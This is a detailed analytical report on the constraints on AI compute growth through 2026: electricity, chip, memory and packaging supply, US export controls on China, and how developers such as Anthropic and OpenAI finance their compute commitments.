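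The 76 gigawatts are an upper limit on what flexibility could do, because the study left out transmission. A region may have spare capacity that its lines can't deliver to the data centre, in which case cutting back at the regional peak doesn't help. The study also assumed that all the new load would take part. Ostrovsky doubts that this is easy, since data centres would otherwise be doing it already. It is difficult partly because chips working on one training run have to stay synchronized, so switching some of them off disrupts the rest. Serving customers and running small experiments account for most of a developer's compute, and this work is easier to pause or move.

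Developers can also build data centers far from their researchers, who don't need to live near the chips. Epoch AI's data include a site in the United Arab Emirates that should supply OpenAI with 250,000 H100 equivalents in December 2026 and 2 million by 2028.

### Splitting a run across sites

If training had to happen in one building, the power available there would cap the size of a run. Ostrovsky points out that the largest American power plant has a capacity of around 7 gigawatts, but on current trends a frontier run could need 10 by the end of the decade.

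The standard way around this is to give each site its own copy of the model. Each copy learns from a different part of the data, and after every step the sites exchange their proposed changes to the model and average them. For a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, these changes would come to 16 terabits per step. If a step took 20 seconds, the link would need to carry 0.8 terabits a second, and a single pair of modern optical fibres can carry more than ten times that. Distance adds little delay, since light crosses 1,000 kilometres of fibre in about 5 milliseconds.

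Google's 2023 technical report on Gemini describes training the largest version across several data centres, with all the chips synchronised. This shows that the method works at 2023 scale, between sites that one company owned and had linked by its own network. A 10-gigawatt run would need more capacity on the links between sites and would have more hardware failures, and nobody has publicly demonstrated one.

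Splitting a training run across sites lets a developer combine several grid connections of a size that utilities can supply, though it doesn't create any electricity. This matters only for the final run, because experiments and service to customers consist of many separate jobs that a developer can spread over as many sites as it likes.

### Are chips waiting for power?

Nobody publishes a count of finished chips sitting in warehouses or of empty buildings that have power. Chips would be piling up if power were the binding constraint for the whole industry, and buildings with power would be standing empty if chips were the constraint.

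The biggest buyers of power are among those who say a lack of it is holding AI back. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that every future data centre will be "power-limited". CSIS reported in early 2025 that the largest cloud companies lacked power for chips they already held. In *The Grid Can't Wait and Neither Can America*, the investment firm Stonepeak blames power shortages for an $80 billion backlog of orders at Microsoft's cloud business and estimates that 26% of the capacity expected last year was delayed. All of these claims warrant some caution, because Stonepeak invests in infrastructure and technology executives have an interest in faster permits.

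Records of individual sites suggest modest delays. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that New Carlisle would pass 1 gigawatt of total facility power in January 2026 and Colossus 2 in February. New Carlisle reached that level by late March. Colossus 2 had about 690 megawatts in early April and passed 1 gigawatt by mid-June. The expected completion of Fairwater in Wisconsin has moved from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028. Satellite images can't show what caused these delays, but the grid queue is unlikely to have caused the one at Colossus 2, which has its own turbines.

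Chips were scarce as well. Packaging and memory limited how many chips manufacturers could make in 2025, and hourly rents for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, as Epoch AI reports. High rents could result from a shortage of chips or of something needed to run them, such as electricity. But cloud companies have kept increasing their chip orders, which they would have little reason to do if they had large stocks of idle chips, unless they feared losing their place in the queue for the next generation.

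Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running. It obtained this range by assuming a lag of one or two quarters between sale and use. In a market that triples in a year, ordinary installation times would leave millions of new chips idle at any moment, even without a power shortage. A power shortage would lengthen the lag, but at CoreWeave, the only company for which Epoch AI gives dates, the lag shortened during 2025.

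Power was probably not the binding constraint on the industry's total compute in 2026, though it determined where some sites were built and when they opened. It could become the constraint later, because new power lines and plants take longer to build than data centres. At Colossus 2, chips, cooling and generation have so far arrived almost together. In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the site had chips for at least 830 megawatts, cooling for 850 and generation for 900. It expects the site to have 1.5 gigawatts of generation by February 2027 but permanent cooling for only about 1.39, so SpaceXAI may have to bring in mobile coolers to use all its power.

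## Chips, memory and export controls

An AI chip depends on five industries, and over several years its output can't grow faster than the slowest of them.

| Stage | Main makers | Time to add capacity | Supply in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | about 3 years for a new site | too few for 2027 and 2028 |
| Logic wafers | TSMC | 1½ to 2 years for a new plant | newest lines full |
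| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 2 years for a plant, 4 to 5 to end the shortage of wafers | scarce, perhaps until 2030 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Amkor, SPIL | under 2 years | scarce |
| Servers | Foxconn and other assemblers | about a month to start on a new model | growing fast |

### Lithography and logic wafers

Lithography machines use light to print circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. It sold 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026, at about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML plans to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and another 30% in 2028, but it said in October that this won't satisfy its customers in either year. The first phase of its new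 site in Eindhoven won't be ready until 2029, Channel NewsAsia's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026) reports. Until then, ASML will also sell upgrades that let existing machines process more wafers.

Most of the EUV machines that make AI processors are in TSMC's factories in Taiwan. In 2026 Nvidia, Google and Amazon all moved their main AI chips to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026) cites SemiAnalysis estimates that demand for this process would exceed capacity in the second half of the year. AI's share of the output would rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027, mostly by displacing smartphone chips.

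The shortage is partly the result of TSMC's caution. Its capital expenditure didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025, more than two years after the AI boom began. The company now has nearly 20 plants under way. According to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026), one new 3-nanometre plant in Tainan should start mass production in the first half of 2027 and another a year later, and capacity for the newer 2-nanometre process should more than double in 2027. Even so, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told shareholders in June that it would be "a long time" before the company could meet demand. Thubron adds in *TSMC CEO says it will be "a long time"* that slow environmental permits and a lack of workers are delaying its American plants.

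TSMC would lose a lot of money if its chips sat in warehouses for lack of electricity. Wei said in October that he had sent staff to the United States to check cloud companies' progress on buildings and power supply, and that the reports were good, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*. He has an interest in reassuring investors, but his account is some further evidence that power wasn't yet holding back the industry as a whole.

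AI chipmakers can take over the smartphone makers' wafers only once. If the combined computing power of new AI chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, and each chip gets 44% faster a year, as Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed, the number of chips has to grow by about 74% a year. In 2027, the rise in AI's share of 3-nanometre output from 60% to 86% would supply 43% growth, so total 3-nanometre output would need to rise by only 21%. In 2028, a rise from 86% to 100% would add at most 16%, so total output would have to rise by about 50%, and after that by the full 74% a year. This estimate leaves out the AI chips that will move to 2-nanometre lines, but it suggests that the wafer shortage could get worse around 2028 even if TSMC opens all its plants on time.

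### Memory, packaging and servers

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor so data can move between the two quickly. It takes about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory, and the latest generation may take nearly four times as much. By May 2026, memory made up nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

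South Korea's SK Hynix is the largest maker of HBM, with about 57% of the market. On 28 October 2026 it warned that the memory shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Its long-term contracts already cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026), a company blog post that cites the earnings call, reports that customers are asking for more than twice as much HBM as SK Hynix can ship.

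A company that earns 80% operating margins during a shortage benefits when its customers expect the shortage to last. The chairman of its parent, SK Group, had also given 2030 as the date in March, but he explained that the industry's supply of memory wafers was more than 20% below demand and that adding wafers takes at least four to five years. Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026) reports that new plants from Samsung and Micron should open in 2028, so some relief may come earlier.

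Investors are less sure that demand will hold up. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen to less than half their mid-year peak on fears that AI spending would slow. The company is investing rather cautiously, given that it expects four more years of shortage. It plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, a third more than in 2025 but less than half of its operating profit in the third quarter alone.

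Nvidia's purchases are better evidence than the forecast, since Nvidia would lose money if the shortage ended early. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in the spring to $279 billion in the summer and $390 billion in late October. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the latest increase was mainly for multi-year memory contracts. These contracts also keep the memory away from competitors, so Nvidia might sign them even if it expected the shortage to ease a little sooner.

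Packaging is also scarce. Wei said in October that TSMC still couldn't meet demand for its main packaging method, CoWoS, despite adding a lot of capacity every year. Nvidia is paying for other suppliers to expand, with a deal worth almost $3 billion at the packaging company Amkor and billions more invested at SPIL, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026). This shortage should be easier to fix than the others because packaging plants are quick to build. SK Hynix planned to finish one for HBM in about 20 months.

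Server assembly was the least serious constraint on compute in late 2026. Nvidia sold nearly $20 billion of its new Vera Rubin systems in their first quarter of production shipments. Its largest customers got them running in about a month, half the time the previous generation had taken.

### Shortages that money can solve

During a global chip shortage, one developer can still get more chips by outbidding other buyers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. Epoch AI published estimates for each of the five in September 2026.

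| End of 2025 | H100 equivalents (millions) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

The middle estimates add up to 6.1 million chips, or 38% of the world's working chips if there were 16 million and 51% if there were 12 million. The rest served smaller developers, open models, scientific and video models, and the recommender systems that choose posts and ads on social media.

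Anthropic has shown how a developer can use this headroom to get more compute without anyone making another chip. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, about twice what it spent on compute in 2025. Colossus 1 alone holds about 300,000 H100 equivalents, equal to a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

A developer can't outgrow the world forever, though. If its compute grows g-fold a year and the world's grows w-fold, the time it takes to go from a share s of the world's compute to one half is:

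t = ln(0.5/s) / ln(g/w)

The table applies this to a developer that starts with 12%, roughly OpenAI's starting share. It first uses annual growth of 3.3-fold in the world's stock, then the 2.6-fold that Epoch AI reported in November 2026.

| Developer's growth | World grows 3.3-fold | World grows 2.6-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year | 7.4 years | 3.3 years |
| 6-fold a year | 2.4 years | 1.7 years |

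The recent slowdown in the growth of the world's compute therefore more than halves the time for which a developer can keep growing fourfold a year. Competition for the same chips shortens that time further. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If both grow fourfold a year while the world grows 2.6-fold, they will have half of it by the spring of 2028. At about the same time, smartphone makers will have few wafers left to give up.

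After that, a leading developer's compute could grow only slightly faster than the world's total compute. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth would require global AI capital expenditure to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers that feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

### Whether demand will outrun supply

In a May 2026 Epoch AI analysis of a possible compute crunch, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated how many tokens the world's chips could produce for users. They assumed that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's AI compute, were serving Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters.

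To answer a request, the chips first read the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. They then write the answer one token at a time, and for every token they have to fetch the model's 500 gigabytes of parameters from memory. A rack of 72 chips can share each fetch among all the users it is serving. If it serves B users at once, each with a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, all the answers together take:

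time in milliseconds = the larger of 1.5B and 869 + 0.5B

The 1.5B is time spent on arithmetic, and the other expression is time spent moving data. The rack does both at once, so the slower one determines the total time. With fewer than about 869 users, memory is slower, and each extra user adds to the total output. Above that number, arithmetic is slower, and extra users only make everyone wait longer.

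Emberson and Sevilla then fitted the model to 111 real test runs, which cut the estimated output of a rack by more than a third. They found that the world's supply of tokens grows about 3.4-fold a year.

Demand is harder to measure. The number of tokens Google processes has been growing about tenfold a year, and so has the estimated total for all providers. To gauge the level of demand, Emberson and Sevilla considered the roughly 47% of the world's 30 million software engineers who use AI every day. If all of them used it as heavily as Meta's staff do, or as heavily as Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers to, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

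The table combines these numbers, assuming that demand keeps growing tenfold and supply 3.4-fold from the end of 2025.

| Length of prompt | Supply, end of 2025 (output tokens a second) | Demand passes supply if it starts at 200 million | If it starts at 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | after 4.3 years | after 1.5 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | after 3.2 years | after 5 months |
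| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | after 10 months | already short |

The model's estimates of when the shortage would arrive range from 2025 to 2030, so it is more useful for showing whom the shortage would affect first. A coding agent's average request has about 25,000 tokens of input, and long sessions have far more, so agents would run short years before people who ask a chatbot simple questions.

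The starting figures are rough and could be too high or too low. The supply figure leaves out 60% of the world's compute but includes chips that developers use for research. The upper figure for demand is a spending allowance, which engineers may not use up. The projected growth in supply looks optimistic because it assumes that the memory bandwidth of the world's chips will grow about fourfold a year, which will be difficult if memory stays scarce until 2030.

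In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans considers the shortage temporary. He attributes the shortage of early 2026 to a sudden rise in demand from software development alone, and expects a trillion dollars or more of new data centres and rapid gains in efficiency to relieve it. He may be right about the price of today's models, but the OpenAI researchers who more than doubled their use of agents in a month are also software developers, and cheaper tokens would give them a reason to use even more.

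### Who may buy the chips

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026 it relaxed the rules for Nvidia's H200, which has the same computing power as an H100 but more memory. Officials would now review export applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25% tariff as they passed through the country.

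The US government then cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but by mid-May Nvidia hadn't delivered any, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Beijing was now the obstacle, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. In the quarter to 25 October Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China, about 2% of its data-centre revenue. Several large internet companies had received around 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't yet let them into the mainland. The chips in Hong Kong amount to nearly as much compute as SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

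Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 aims to end this by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that it will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Over 100 days at 40% of their peak rate, 750 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifteenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. A Chinese developer could still rent enough computing power to test ideas in small models but not enough to train a large one.

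The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI expects to use a large site, though approved companies are exempt there. The rule may not survive a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, and had asked Congress to change that by law.

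The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expects no loss because other customers are waiting for the same chips. If she is right, the controls move compute from Chinese developers to everyone else without reducing the world's total, and slightly ease the shortage for American developers.

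### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

Chinese companies' demand for foreign chips suggests that the controls do constrain them. Before the controls tightened, Nvidia had about 95% of China's market for advanced chips, so Chinese companies had few alternatives. If Jefferies is roughly right, they were about to rent a great deal of compute abroad. At $30,000 per H100, its forecast amounts to between 1.5 and 2.1 million H100 equivalents, about as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The total would be higher with newer chips, which offer more computing power for the money.

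The quality of Chinese models is the best evidence on the other side. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best models with openly published weights have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. This is an indirect but fair measure of Chinese progress, since the strongest open model in May 2026 was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot. By the delay formula, a four-month lag at fourfold annual growth corresponds to 37% less compute. The actual compute gap seems to be much larger. OpenAI spent over twenty times as much on research compute as MiniMax or Z.ai did, which would correspond to a lag of more than two years.

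Chinese developers might be closing most of that gap by copying what others have discovered, which takes less compute than discovering it. In that case, the controls could add little to the lag but still make it hard for a Chinese developer to take the lead. The gap in spending also reflects how little money MiniMax and Z.ai have, which the controls don't explain.

Critics argue that the controls backfire by giving China a reason to build its own chip industry. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese companies stepped up work on their own AI chips after 2022, and that Huawei's Ascend 910C made significant progress. It also reports that American officials approved the H200 partly to slow this work. Beijing's response suggests that the approval came too late. The Chinese government left 600,000 chips in Hong Kong during a worldwide shortage, apparently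 because it valued an independent chip industry more than faster AI progress that year.

The November rule is harder on Chinese developers, because they could previously make up for missing chips by renting compute abroad. If a developer rents half its compute abroad and loses access to that half, the formula gives a delay of six months at fourfold annual growth, which is longer than the lag Epoch AI measured in the spring.

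## Paying for compute: revenue, investors and debt

AI developers pay for compute with revenue from customers, money from new shareholders, and loans. The companies that sell them chips and cloud services also buy their shares and guarantee their debts.

### Spending, commitments and plans

Spending is money a company has already paid, while a compute commitment covers future capacity. A plan is an intention the company can drop without paying anyone.

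Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. By November it had commitments of $900.9 billion, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may pay under arrangements with no fixed price, which are closer to plans than commitments.

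Some commitments are firmer than others. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their capacity, though only as they deliver it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Either side can end its original contract for the Colossus data centres with 90 days' notice, according to the investment firm Inter Capital.

Journalists published very different totals for Anthropic's commitments in the autumn of 2026.

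| Total | Published | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | 29 September | expected spending over ten years, about 80% of it payable regardless of use |
| over $600 billion | 20 October | signed deals (up to $750 billion with those under negotiation) |
| $542 to $567 billion | 26 October | $417 billion signed since the end of 2025, plus reserved capacity for 2028 to 2031 |
| $807 billion | 26 October | signed deals and potential spending |
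| $895.4 billion | 2 November | purchases and leases, many lasting until 2045 |

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites Reuters and MarketWatch for the first and fourth totals. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal for the second. The third comes from Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports the last, which Anthropic disclosed.

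New leases explain much of the rise. At the end of June, Anthropic had $321 billion of leases that hadn't yet begun, and by its November filings it had $451.2 billion. The $518 billion also covered only ten years, and Forlini's total left out contracts signed before 2026.

The payment schedule is a better guide than any total to whether Anthropic can afford its compute commitments. The company owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, and about $452 billion by the end of 2030, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's $1.4 trillion IPO faces a $901 billion question*. The $70.7 billion is roughly three times what Anthropic spent on compute in the previous twelve months, and slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace.

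### Who can pay from revenue

Anthropic's revenue more than covers its compute bill. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was $16.3 billion, nearly twice what it spent on compute and infrastructure. In the third quarter, its revenue was $17 billion and it spent nearly $10 billion. Its operating loss for the first half was $693 million. Its net loss was much larger, at $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that came from an accounting rule. Anthropic had borrowed money from investors who can swap the loans for shares. When its valuation rises, those loans are worth more, and Anthropic has to record the increase as a loss, although it pays no cash.

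OpenAI is in a weaker position. In the third quarter it had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. The adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to compute in 2026 averages $12.5 billion a quarter, more than its third-quarter revenue, so it needs investors or lenders to pay the difference. In October it was seeking $30 billion from investors, according to The News International's *US tech stocks tumble as AI spending jitters spark market sell-off*. That would last about eight months if its cash burn matched its adjusted loss, though cash burn also depends on when bills fall due.

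Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to a November 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. If both trends continue, Anthropic will overtake OpenAI around the end of 2027.

Revenue is a risky basis for contracts that last a decade or more. Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, and 48% comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell competing models. OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to win business customers. Revenue that grows this fast is also hard to measure. OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to Landymore (2026),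 in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*.

The largest technology companies have much more revenue, but together they now spend more on capital projects than their operations bring in. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had capital expenditure of $230.4 billion in their most recent quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* calculates that this was $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, and that only Microsoft covered its spending without using savings or outside money. Epoch AI had predicted in June that this shortfall would begin in the third quarter. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that five technology giants may spend as much as $828 billion in 2026.

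### Borrowing against future rent

A young company with fast-growing revenue would normally struggle to borrow tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic got around this:

1. A company set up for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion from investment funds and banks.
2. It uses the money to buy Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
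3. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money by selling the chips, and Broadcom, which makes the chips with Google, covers most of any remaining loss.

Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of that, $24 billion. They demanded 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion of the debt, which has no guarantee and is repaid last from Anthropic's payments. Based on that difference in rates, the guarantee saves Anthropic at most $660 million a year on the $24 billion. The actual saving is smaller, because part of the difference reflects the guaranteed lenders being repaid first.

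Data centre buildings are financed in a similar way. Developers borrowed $15.2 billion to build five for Anthropic, and Google guarantees part of the rent. Epoch AI concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute, partly because lenders had agreed to much of this financing before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. In October Broadcom announced another deal, worth $63 billion.

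Such borrowing can fail even while the developer keeps paying its bills, because each new deal needs lenders willing to hold more AI debt and guarantors whose own credit is still good.

### Circular financing

Financing is circular when a supplier funds a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $15 billion more, and Anthropic has committed $110 billion to Amazon's cloud. Google has invested $23 billion in Anthropic and promised $20 billion, and Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion. Amazon also gives Anthropic a credit line that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

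Critics argue that suppliers are partly buying their own products, which makes demand look stronger than it is. The arrangement also concentrates risk. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would lose a major customer and owe lenders up to $29 billion at the same time, probably while used chips were selling badly.

Defenders see this as ordinary supplier credit. A supplier profits from each sale, has longer experience with the product than a bank, and can use its good credit to help a customer with weaker credit borrow. They can also point to the $4.5 billion that outside lenders provided without a guarantee.

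How much this matters depends on whether customers' money or suppliers' money pays for the compute. So far, Anthropic has used customers' money. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, so it could hardly have been passing its investors' cash back to them on a large scale. The critics have a better case about the future. Amazon and Google have invested or promised a total of $76 billion, a third of the $231 billion that Anthropic owes them. The rest must come from customers or other investors, and much of the revenue that would pay for it doesn't exist yet.

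### When revenue falls short

Suppose a developer expects revenue of $100 billion and budgets all of it: $20 billion for staff and other costs, $30 billion for compute to serve customers, and $50 billion for research compute. A price war then cuts revenue by 20%, leaving the developer $20 billion short with just as many customers to serve.

If the developer could cancel its contracts, it would give up $20 billion of research compute. If it couldn't, switching chips off would save no money, so it would have to rent them out, possibly while other developers were doing the same. At half price, it would have to rent out $40 billion worth of chips to raise $20 billion. The last column uses the delay formula with fourfold annual growth.

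| How the developer finds the money | Research compute left | Cut | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels contracts | $30 billion | 40% | 4½ months |
| Rents out chips at half price | $10 billion | 80% | 14 months |
| Uses savings | $50 billion | none | none |

Non-cancellable commitments therefore double the cut in this example. The cut would be smaller if revenue fell because customers left, since research could use the chips that had served them. A developer with enough savings to meet its commitments could even end up with more research compute than before.

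Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in early 2026 that the company would go bankrupt if it bought enough compute for tenfold annual growth but grew only fivefold. Anthropic has since built up large reserves. It held $131.7 billion at the end of June and expected at least $84.6 billion more from its listing and a share sale to business partners. This money would last until about the start of 2030 if revenue stayed at the third quarter's annual rate of $68 billion, Anthropic bought no compute beyond its existing commitments, and its other costs stayed at about $31 billion a year. Even if revenue fell by half, the money would last until about the start of 2029.

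### The fall in AI shares

The Nasdaq Composite, an American index dominated by technology companies, reached a record on 6 October 2026 and then fell in several steps, including a 2.86% drop on 30 October. National Herald's *Nasdaq slides as tech earnings deepen doubts over AI spending returns* attributes that drop to disappointing results and heavier borrowing for AI. Less than a week later, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% after midterm voters backed limits on data centres (Stanciuc 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*).

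On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's listing, the S&P 500 fell 3.7% and Nvidia 14%, following reports that regulators were investigating Nvidia's accounts. That week was the Nasdaq 100's worst since March 2020, according to IANS's *Nasdaq posts worst week since Covid-19 pandemic over AI-linked fears* (2026). Share prices recovered somewhat by the end of the month, but Nvidia was still about 37% below its October peak, according to The Korea Times' *Wall St rises as AI rebound continues, though November losses loom* (2026). *Nasdaq Composite Today* (Duprey, 2026) describes another fall in AI shares on 4 December, after a report that OpenAI had missed its targets.

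Lower share prices affect a company's funding indirectly. The company must sell a larger stake to raise a given sum, and the fall can frighten lenders. By 9 November, some banks that had been eager to finance AI deals weeks earlier were reluctant even when Google or Anthropic backed the debt, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff*. This weakens Epoch AI's August conclusion, which depended on lenders accepting such guarantees.

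Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports that the yield on the cloud company CoreWeave's bonds rose to almost 18%. A gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip. Borrowing all of that at 18% instead of 5.75% would add $4.7 billion a year in interest, eight times the site's electricity bill. Few borrowers are as financially stretched as CoreWeave, but developers rent much of their compute from companies like it. If those companies can't borrow, new capacity could arrive late even for a developer with plenty of cash.

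The available reports mostly show large companies keeping or raising their spending plans. *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all signalled in late October that they would keep investing heavily. *CoreWeave Sinks 11%, Nebius Tumbles 9%* (Moadel, 2026) instead suggests that Microsoft and Alphabet were starting to pull back. Kitson's account fits better with the reasons given for Alphabet's record one-day fall, which included its spending outlook and rising cash outflows. Meta raised its forecast for the year, and Anthropic's disclosed commitments grew slightly between 2 and 10 November.

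The largest cloud companies may still cut capital expenditure. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of them to announce a cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to increase capital expenditure. Shareholders might reward a cut. On one day in September, Nvidia's shares fell while those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) links this to investors favouring companies that could profit from spending less.

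### Running out of GDP

Over the longer run, the size of the economy limits what anyone can spend on compute. The economist Basil Halperin calls this "running out of GDP". Epoch AI estimates that AI capital expenditure is approaching $1 trillion a year, which is nearly 1% of the world's output and 3% of America's.

If AI spending grows h-fold a year and output grows e-fold, spending rises from a share a of output to a share b in:

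t = ln(b/a) / ln(h/e)

The table starts from 1% of world output and assumes that world output grows 5% a year, including inflation. The largest cloud companies' capital expenditure has been growing about 1.7-fold a year, but fourfold annual growth in compute would require that spending to at least double each year.

| Growth in AI spending | Reaches 10% of output | Reaches 25% of output |
|---|---|---|
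| 1.7-fold a year | 4.8 years | 6.7 years |
| 2-fold a year | 3.6 years | 5.0 years |

Investment of all kinds, from housing to roads, takes up about a quarter of world output, so growth in AI spending would have to slow well before it reached that level. Once AI's share of output stopped rising, compute could grow only through economic growth and better chips. If chips got 44% faster each year at the same price, compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year.

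AI could raise this limit by making the economy grow faster, but a modest boost would hardly help. If output grew 10% a year instead of 5%, AI spending growing 1.7-fold a year would reach 10% of output only six months later. For spending to grow at that rate for ten years without passing 10%, output would have to grow about 35% a year, far faster than any large economy has grown for a decade.

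## How a stock market listing affects research budgets

In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public, and investors can then trade them on a stock exchange. Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 was the largest on record. It broke the record set in June by SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI. A listing affects an AI developer in several ways, only some of which favour research compute.

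| What changes | Likely effect on research compute |
|---|---|
| The company gets new money | Higher, if it can find more compute to buy |
| It can raise money again quickly | Higher, as long as its share price holds up |
| It must publish accounts every quarter | Unclear: lenders get better information, but investors see what research costs |
| Shareholders want profits | Lower |
| Investors can sue over misleading statements | Small |
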